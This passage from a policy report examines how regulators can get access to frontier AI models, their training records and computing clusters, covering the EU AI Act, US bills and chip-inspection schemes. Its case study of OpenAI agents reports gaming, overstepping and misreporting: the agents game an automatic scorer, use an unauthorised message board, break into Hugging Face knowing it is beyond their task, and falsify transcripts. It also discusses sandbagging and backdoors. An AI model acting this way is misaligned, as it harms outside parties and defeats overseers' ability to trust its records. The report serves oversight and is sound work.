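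Even AL1 exceeds the access some companies have given. Outside evaluators have sometimes had a week or less, rather than the 20 business days in AL1. They may also receive very little information. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which is better than no information but gave METR no evidence to check.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities let an evaluator get precise results from fewer questions, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, is very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset.

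These levels describe the access a developer might give evaluators under the Code. A supervisor that doubts the evaluators' results, or never receives them, needs its own power to demand access.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act provides that power. As published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting a board of national representatives. The AI Office may do so to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models), particularly after a serious warning from the panel of independent scientists.

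The Office has to ask for documents before testing a model only when it is checking compliance. If officials believe that a model could help people carry out devastating cyberattacks, they can go straight to testing. The Office can choose to begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

The Act itself gives little detail on what access involves. Under Article 92, the Commission may request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but the article does not mention weights. The request must give reasons and contain much the same details as a demand for documents.

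The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the detail. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2, the Commission starts by adopting a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It may include:

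- APIs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" while interacting with the model.

The last item probably matters most for sandbagging. The regulation doesn't define "system state" either, but the term naturally covers whatever the system holds in memory as it works, which would include activations and hidden instructions. An examiner who can modify that state can test whether suppressing a pattern raises the score. Access to the hosting infrastructure could also help the examiner confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

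The regulation adds that access may include, but is not limited to, all levels of access that the provider gives its employees. This applies only to access to the model. For example, an examiner could use an internal version of the model with the same permissions as a staff researcher, but the provision would not obviously let the examiner read the company's email or attend its meetings. It also does not necessarily cover a different model that the company has not released.

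A provider could formally comply and still make the evaluation useless. If an examiner needed to put 10,000 questions to a model ten times each, and the provider allowed 1,000 queries a day, the test would take 100 days. The regulation therefore lets the Commission set minimum standards for speed and capacity. It also requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that silently blocked virology questions would breach that duty. A contract that stopped the examiner from fine-tuning the model would arguably breach it too, if fine-tuning were the only way to answer the question under examination.

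The Commission may also require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. It could do this simply by adding the examiner's questions to the next round of training. But logs also protect the company from thieves and careless examiners, and disabling them weakens that protection.

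A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would also give officials access to weights and code, but the EU's power is already law.

### What changed between March and July

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft already included almost the whole list, and two trade associations told the Commission that the draft went too far.

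BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove all references to third-party access to weights. It argued that developers must guard their weights closely, and that an EU demand for them would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or hostile interests. It also said that access to weights goes well beyond what a supervisor needs, because anyone who has them can retrain the model for other purposes. As alternatives, it suggested controlled and logged API access, jointly agreed tests, or secure computing environments that keep the weights with the developer.

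BSA's wording suggests more disagreement than there is. "Access to model weights" could mean either a copy on a government server or an examiner working with the weights on the developer's own machines. The regulation allows both and leaves the choice to each decision. A secure environment that let an examiner read activations and fine-tune the model would meet BSA's main concern and do nearly everything the sandbagging investigation requires, whereas an API that returned only text would not do both.

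BSA also wanted the Commission to drop source code, arguing that access to it adds nothing of value and could expose it to competitors. The request was odd because Article 92 itself mentions source code, so the Commission could have demanded it even if the implementing regulation had left it out. BSA had a stronger case for limiting the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. Many developers rent servers from cloud companies and may have no right to give officials access to them. If a developer has published its weights, thousands of unrelated organisations may be running the model. The final text does not include the limit BSA requested.

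CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted APIs to be the preferred method and deeper access to be a last resort, but did not ask for an outright ban on weight access. The Commission did not adopt that order of preference. After BSA complained that the draft did not tie access to the evaluation's objectives, the Commission added a requirement that access be appropriate to them. A provider could rely on this requirement in court, though "appropriate" is a looser test than the "necessary and proportionate" that BSA wanted.

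The Commission moved away from what industry wanted on employees' access. The draft listed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and both associations objected. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports a different objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which called it an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". This objection is a good one, because a company that lets hundreds of engineers experiment with its weights would have to open them to the Commission, while a more secretive competitor could offer much less. The Commission addressed it in the final text by adding "but is not limited to", so employees' access can no longer be read as a ceiling on the Commission's. AI & Partners had instead asked for access limited to what was necessary.

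The draft would have let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text retains the power but makes a small concession by saying only "disable", so a company can keep its logging system installed and switch it back on when the examiners leave. CCIA Europe had wanted the power deleted, arguing that it conflicted with the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. BSA had proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, which would still be sensible. Nothing in the regulation prevents the Commission from agreeing to one.

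The duty to avoid obstructive constraints may be new in the final text, since neither PPC Land nor Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mentions it in its account of the draft. Digital Watch describes a duty to provide access in a "timely and effective manner", whereas the final text requires it "without undue delay" and within the time limit in the decision. The Commission also raised the minimum time companies have to answer its preliminary findings before a fine from 14 days to 21. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

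The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, welcomed the list of access methods and asked for longer evaluations of the riskiest models, which officials could extend if the independent experts needed more time. The final text sets no minimum length for evaluations. It requires each decision to set a deadline for the company to grant access, but that deadline doesn't determine how long the examiner's access may last.

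Uuk also asked the Commission to state that it can test a model both with and without its safeguards. Evaluators need both tests to detect dangerous abilities that safeguards can hide but an attacker might later unlock, and to measure how well the safeguards work. The Commission did not add this explicitly. Officials could probably still get a helpful-only version if the company's staff use one, or argue that withholding it would materially impede the evaluation. If no such version exists, the regulation does not clearly require the company to train one.

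A company that thinks the list goes too far can still challenge a decision in the Court of Justice. It would argue that an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does, and that Article 92 does not mention weights or employees' access. The Commission would reply that these are "further appropriate technical means". The Commission probably has the stronger argument on weights, at least where testing through an API can't answer the question. An unexplained order to hand over everything any employee can use would be much harder to defend.

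### Choosing the examiners

The Commission may do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. Article 4 lets it invite applications and keep a standing list, from which it can pick experts without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or appoint experts under the EU's ordinary contracting rules. The Commission kept the option of using panel members despite an objection from CCIA Europe that the same scientists might raise an alarm about a model and then be paid to test it.

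Under Article 3, the Commission must consider several factors when it judges an expert's independence, including shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contract with an AI model provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission only has to take these links into account, so it can still appoint an expert who has them. Strict exclusion would rule out many of the people best able to do the work. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, which is a contract.

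The Future of Life Institute proposed a more gradual approach. Until August 2028, people could move straight from a developer to testing models for the Commission, because few others have the skills. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Experts would also have to wait a year after an appointment before working for a provider, to discourage them from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job. Article 3 contains no waiting period, but it does require a declaration of interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft.

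Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess the expert's security arrangements, and experts must promise to keep what they see confidential. CCIA Europe wanted appointment to depend on verified security, and a duty to delete material afterwards, but Article 3 requires neither.

The final text gives companies a limited right to object to an expert. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave them no formal way to do so, even though they may know about an expert's ties to a competitor. A provider can now send the Commission reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This very high bar is presumably meant to stop companies from using objections to delay a test. The provision on dismissal also refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently because of a drafting error.

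### The Mythos dispute and the first weeks of the new powers

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026, after the spring talks between Anthropic and the Commission about Mythos. During those talks, officials could ask for access, but Anthropic could decide whether to grant it.

If the same thing happened now, the Commission could consult the board, adopt a decision that named the kind of access it wanted and set a deadline, and fine the company if it refused. It would not have to wait for an incident or prove a breach. But the Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer could argue that a model it offers to nobody in Europe falls outside Article 92. That could exclude its most dangerous model, which it may well hold back or share with only a few partners abroad. Full enforcement also begins only in August 2027 for models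 that were on the market before August 2025, PPC Land reports. These would include o3, the model METR could not fully assess.

The Commission does not appear to have published an access decision in the roughly two months since the powers took effect. The powers may still have had influence, because a company that knows the Commission can compel access has a good reason to offer it first, on terms it can help to shape. The public might never hear about such an offer.

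### Government testing by agreement

The British and American governments rely on agreements with developers. Their testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which began as AI safety institutes. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a joint test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1 and noted that an updated version might behave differently. They also noted that they had measured only certain capabilities at one moment, with methods that were still changing quickly. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

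According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have since given both bodies several versions of their filters, with details of how the safeguards work, their known weaknesses and the scores that the filters assign to particular messages. An evaluator who can see those scores can tell whether an attack nearly succeeded, which makes it much easier to find one that succeeds. This access to safeguards is deeper than many statutory drafts would guarantee, and the companies gave it because they wanted help fixing the weaknesses.

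The drawback is that the developer sets the terms. It can offer a week or a month of access and choose which version of the model to provide. It may also control what the public learns. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve what METR published. The Commission needs no such approval for its conclusions, but it has no duty to publish them. The Future of Life Institute asked for summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation does not require them.

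## Access to training logs and internal evaluations

An inspector needs the developer's records, mainly training logs, test results and transcripts of internal use. Testing a finished model may not reveal why it behaves as it does, or what it did inside the company before release.

### What the records add

Much of a frontier model's later training consists of tasks that software scores. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including any cheating the software failed to detect. Inspectors need the logs to see what earned the reward, because the training code shows only what the developer meant to reward. They could pull a few hundred of the highest-scoring transcripts and check how many contain an honest solution.

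Test records can expose selective reporting. In the earlier example, a model scored 40% on 200 questions, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Suppose a developer runs ten such tests, each with new questions, and publishes only the lowest score. On average, that score will be about five points below the model's true level by chance, and nobody can tell from the published figure that the developer ran nine other tests. Dropping a whole test because the model did alarmingly well on it would be worse.

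Dated records can also reveal lapses that inspectors could not find by testing the finished model. For example, scores at successive checkpoints might show that a model became good at hacking in March, while permission records show that the company did not restrict staff access to it until June.

If a company never releases a model, the company's records may be the only evidence about it that outsiders can get. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so nobody outside the company could test it, but the transcripts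 of its actions survived.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine those transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August, after they had pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

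The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and OpenAI's staff retrieved them. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

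METR concluded that it had. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the required method. Many agents given an impossible task started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway.

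Hugging Face's server records could have shown that somebody broke in, but they could hardly have shown why. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that the account contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. Anyone with only that account would have to trust its description of the agents' motives. METR had the raw transcripts, so it could form its own view and quote some of the evidence for it.

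### Too much to read

METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, the set would contain nearly a billion words, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. These transcripts came from about a week of activity, and only from agents that had used the message board.

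The investigators therefore had to rely on AI to do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and glossed over a plainly malicious act by one of the agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying to protect the agents, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

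A supervisor should avoid relying on a developer's own model to investigate that developer. Using a competitor's model would mean sending one company's secrets to another. A model with public weights, running on machines the supervisor controls, would avoid both problems but would probably be somewhat less capable.

The records were also hard to understand without help. The agents' messages often contained the term "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to mean a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name one agent had chosen for itself. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July. An inspector who cannot question staff could easily become confident in a mistaken account. Staff can correct such errors, though there may be legal limits on how a supervisor uses what they say.

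### What was missing from the records

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This method tends to pick out agents that attacked and miss those that took part in earlier discussions or declined to join. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the narrower search to hide anything, but the choice of search terms still skewed the evidence, and a company that wanted to mislead an inspector could make the same choice on purpose.

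METR checked whether the larger set was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any inspector with two sets of records of the same events can use this method. If every item in a random sample of 100 has a match, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all items lack one. The check is weaker when the developer supplies both sets, as OpenAI did here, because the developer could leave the same events out of both.

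Many of the transcripts were incomplete, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and wiped some recent history. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had tampered with the record so that it showed a false result for a command. The cases METR found were all small and obvious experiments, aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Like a bank examiner, an inspector at an AI developer has to consider whether employees have altered the records, but also whether the model has. That is a good reason to keep a copy of the logs somewhere the model cannot reach.

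### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the break-in began in May, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

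Training was probably the most serious exclusion. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions so readily. The investigators could not pursue this, and OpenAI removed some details of the prototype's training from their report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence that its training may have played a part. The training logs could show how large a part, but no outsider appears to have examined them for this purpose.

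OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. The company limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR said that the company had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

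*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where several readers objected to the terms. One argued that nobody should call the work independent "in any sense", because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That reader wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that Congress might have to compel such access after serious incidents. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

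The first reader exaggerates, since METR published much that embarrassed OpenAI and was frank about the limits of its work. The complaint about scope is much stronger, because OpenAI could exclude any question it didn't want answered, however honest the investigators were.

METR has had much less information in the past. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it drew reassurance from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants all developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's findings.

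### Three ways to word the right

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the federal government demand a developer's materials. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes confidential federal filings.

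| | Must the developer keep records? | What can officials read? | Does it cover models never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Raw materials on request, but the list does not mention logs or test results | Probably, though a company could dispute it |
| SB 53 | Only what it redacts from published documents | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Yes |
| ARI blueprint | Yes, with penalties | Regular filings, then internal records if a filing raises concerns | Yes |

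### The Hawley-Blumenthal list

The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 4 requires developers to take part and to provide, "on request", the materials and information the programme needs. These may include:

- "the underlying code" of the system
- "data used to train" it
- "model weights or other adjustable parameters"
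- "the interface engine or other implementation"
- "detailed information regarding the training, model architecture, or other aspects" of it.

The last item would presumably cover training logs, and "other aspects" might cover internal evaluations. But a company could answer a request for "detailed information" with a memo and withhold the logs. Officials could reply that they need the logs, and the bill doesn't say who decides. Legislators could easily fix this by adding logs, transcripts and all test results to the list, including results from abandoned tests.

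The bill doesn't require companies to create or keep any of this material. A company that deletes its transcripts after thirty days can truthfully tell the department that it has none. Federal criminal law forbids destroying records to obstruct an agency, but routine deletion doesn't usually involve that intention.

A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, and cannot release the system until it complies. The bill sets no deadline for answering a request and gives the company no hearing before the fines begin, so it is open to a constitutional challenge based on *Patel*, the case on hotel registers.

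*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the bill has no means of enforcement against systems a company uses only internally. The ban on release does not cover these systems, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. But the daily fine applies to a company that withholds materials, whether or not it has released anything. The paper's stronger argument is that officials must already know whom to ask, since a purely internal system gives no outward sign that it exists.

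A developer would have two further arguments that the bill does not cover an internal model. The bill covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company might say that a research prototype like OpenAI's is not for use in commerce. A court would probably reject this argument if the prototype was helping to build products for sale, but it could still cause delay. The bill also defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Halfway through a training run, when the logs might be most useful, the company could say that its model had not yet reached the threshold. The definition of a developer supports the opposite reading, because it includes anyone taking steps to start such a run.

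Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote a year later, after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill does not appear to have left the committee by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The scheme could also return as part of a larger bill; a 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with nearly identical headings.

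Democrats won both chambers in November, which may improve the chances of some federal AI law. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes passing one as difficult, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

### California's summaries

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, so its scope is clearer than the Senate bill's. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also use quarterly summaries.

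The state receives the company's summary of its own assessment. As Kwon and Casper note, the state does not get the underlying evaluation data and cannot independently check what it is told. A summary of the Hugging Face incident could have accurately reported that some agents attacked an outside company while trying to pass a test, but left out the altered transcripts, the months of earlier warning signs and the possible role of training, and officials would not have known to ask about them.

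Kwon and Casper also point out that SB 53 doesn't say which changes to an internal system require the company to update its disclosures between reports. A model could gain new permissions the week after a summary and keep them for most of a quarter before the state learned of them. Companies must report serious incidents sooner, within 15 days.

SB 53's main record-keeping rule is narrow. A company that redacts part of a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years. This helps an investigator who wants to know what was redacted, but it does not require the company to keep the logs on which the quarterly summaries depend.

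The summaries still have some value. Every quarter, someone at the company has to write down what its internal models might do, and would be taking a risk by lying. Investigators could also later compare the summaries with any surviving records.

### ARI's filings and the records behind them

ARI models its plan on the financial reporting that American law requires of public companies. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter on how far AI was automating their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The plan would apply to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or begun to train, a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. It would cover internal use as well as public release.

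ARI wants the filings to rest on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person has reviewed. If a company reported that people had reviewed 40% of the code its AI wrote, an examiner could count the approvals in the code-review system. Someone can review code without understanding it, so the filings would also have to state whether reviewers had enough time and information to do the job properly. ARI would accept companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, only as a supplement.

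Its blueprint is the only one of the three that would give a company a general duty to keep the records that support its reports. The company would face penalties for failing to keep them or for knowingly making false statements. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the records itself or send an accredited private examiner.

The duty has gaps, though. ARI leaves much of the detail of the filings to later rules and doesn't specify how long companies must keep records, or in what form. It places the duty in the part of its plan about automated research, so a company might argue that it need not keep transcripts from, for example, a biological weapons test. The four-day deadline runs from the discovery of a change, which gives a company an incentive not to look hard for changes. Separate duties to report safety incidents and undergo regular government examinations would partly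 fill these gaps.

### What a duty to keep records would need

Supervisors can already order a company to preserve evidence under some laws, including Article 75a of the EU's AI Act, but an order can't protect records that no longer exist when it arrives. By the time anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in, the early warning signs were about two months old. A useful duty to preserve records would have to start when training starts, cover failed and abandoned tests, and require an index of what the company holds so that an inspector could notice a missing item.

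Test transcripts take up little storage space. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would total about 26 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick. But a single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a long training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. A sensible rule might require companies to keep all their test records but only one checkpoint a week, plus any on which they ran a dangerous-capability test.

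A company that must keep every bad result may decide to run fewer tests. ARI promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but the same records could still prove that the company had broken its own safety rules. Because the most careful developers would otherwise hold the most evidence against themselves, the law would have to require certain tests as well as records of them.

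## Inspection of computing clusters

Inspectors need to check a developer's records against something the developer did not write. The best candidate is the hardware used to train frontier models, which consists of clusters of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network inside a data centre. A developer can't hide this hardware as quickly as it can edit a document.

### What an inspector can see in a data centre

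The simplest job for inspectors is to count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare them with purchase records. They can then read the electricity meter to see how heavily the chips are being used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100 chips, an Nvidia model that researchers often use as a unit. A steady load of 30 megawatts therefore suggests that about 30,000 such chips are in use.

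The cabling gives a clue to what the chips are used for. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and need much faster connections than chips that run a finished model for users. The inspector can also read the log of the software that assigns chips to jobs. This log normally records who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran.

An inspector could conclude from all this that somebody probably ran a very large training job between March and June. The inspector still wouldn't know which model the job produced, what data it used or what the model was for. A model meant for drug discovery and one meant for hacking can use the same chips, cables and electricity, and engineers can give a job any name. The inspector needs the code, data and checkpoints to learn more.

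The visit is still useful because it can reveal a training run that the inspector didn't know to ask about, including one that produced a model the developer uses only internally.

### How long a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the developer gets 40% of that speed. One chip then performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, operations a day. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, which the developer can reach with any combination of chips and days.

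| Chips | Length of the run | Approximate power | Inspections during the run, at one every 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 MW | Three or four |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 30 MW | One or two |
| 200,000 | 14 to 15 days | 200 MW | None, in about 84% of cases |

Quarterly visits would thus catch the 30,000-chip run in progress but would usually miss the 200,000-chip run, even if the developer made no effort to avoid them. A developer that knew the dates in advance could always schedule the 200,000-chip run between visits. Chips three times as fast would shorten that run to less than five days, making it even easier to miss.

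An inspector who arrives late can still check the meter readings and job schedule for the past quarter, but the developer might have been able to alter them. Continuous monitoring solves most of this problem. A sealed meter that reports to the supervisor every hour would record two weeks of power use at 200 megawatts whether or not an inspector was on site. The supervisor could also use the readings to decide when to visit.

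However, a meter at one site can't measure work done at others. The bill's threshold counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer could train a model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, each in a different data centre, and the model would cross the threshold although no single job came close to it. To detect this, an inspector would have to establish that each later job started from the previous job's checkpoint.

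### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

The most fully worked-out answer to what the meter can't show comes from Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody has used a large stock of chips for a forbidden training run, without making developers reveal their models or data. It has four steps:

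1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the chip at random moments and saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Large models are spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of the model. The developer keeps the snapshot. The inspector relies on a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that in practice no other file would match.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. It must then show that training in this way really would have produced the weights in the snapshot.
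3. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site after the developer has removed any sensitive storage. They check the serial number, which also shows that the developer hasn't secretly resold the chip, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer can't train on chips it never declared.

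Inspectors have to handle the chips because an owner with unlimited time and physical access can defeat a chip's security. Most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip, so an owner who cheats risks leaving evidence.

Inspectors need to examine only a few of a developer's chips. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model with twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are evidence of a violation, because the first half is within the limit. If the second half takes a year, it needs about 3,200 chips running at full speed, or 3.2% of the developer's chips. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3% chance of holding the evidence.

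If *q* is that chance and the inspectors want to catch the run with probability *p*, the number of chips they must sample is

*s* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 3% and *p* at 90%, *s* is about 75 chips a year, or roughly six a month out of 100,000. Assuming that the chips run at full speed is cautious, because a developer that got only 40% of that speed would need more chips and be easier to catch. But a run that barely exceeded the limit would probably escape detection, since very few snapshots would date from after it did so. Inspectors could address this by looking for runs half the forbidden size, which would roughly double the sample.

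Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. There are now more chips than he assumed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million from the research group Epoch AI. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times the size of the run in his estimate, and bigger runs are easier to find. With both changes, his formula gives about 46,000 samples a year, which fewer than 50 inspectors could handle.

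Staffing is therefore a smaller obstacle than distinguishing AI training from the other heavy computing that AI chips do, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model. Until somebody finds one, he would exempt some chips from the logging, and a developer could use those for forbidden training. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

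Checking the transcripts is also difficult. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small differences in hardware would keep the results from matching exactly. An inspector would have to repeat selected parts of the run, ideally without seeing the data, and decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. Shavit acknowledges these gaps and presents his scheme as a list of problems to solve, not a system that a supervisor could install.

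### Which methods work now

Later researchers have mostly added to the list of methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspicious site. Only three include rerunning a developer's declared work to check whether the results match.

Wasil and colleagues' 2024 list includes inspections, satellites, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues' 2025 proposal adds tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on the chips, sensors outside the chips and cryptographic proofs of training. The sensors outside the chips measure power use and network traffic. They are especially promising because they might also work on older chips that lack Shavit's security features. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these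 sensors can cover every case.

Visits are the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It reports that Wasil and colleagues thought such methods needed some research but no fundamental breakthrough. It also notes that Brundage and colleagues' most demanding level of audit is not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and destructive testing of sample chips.

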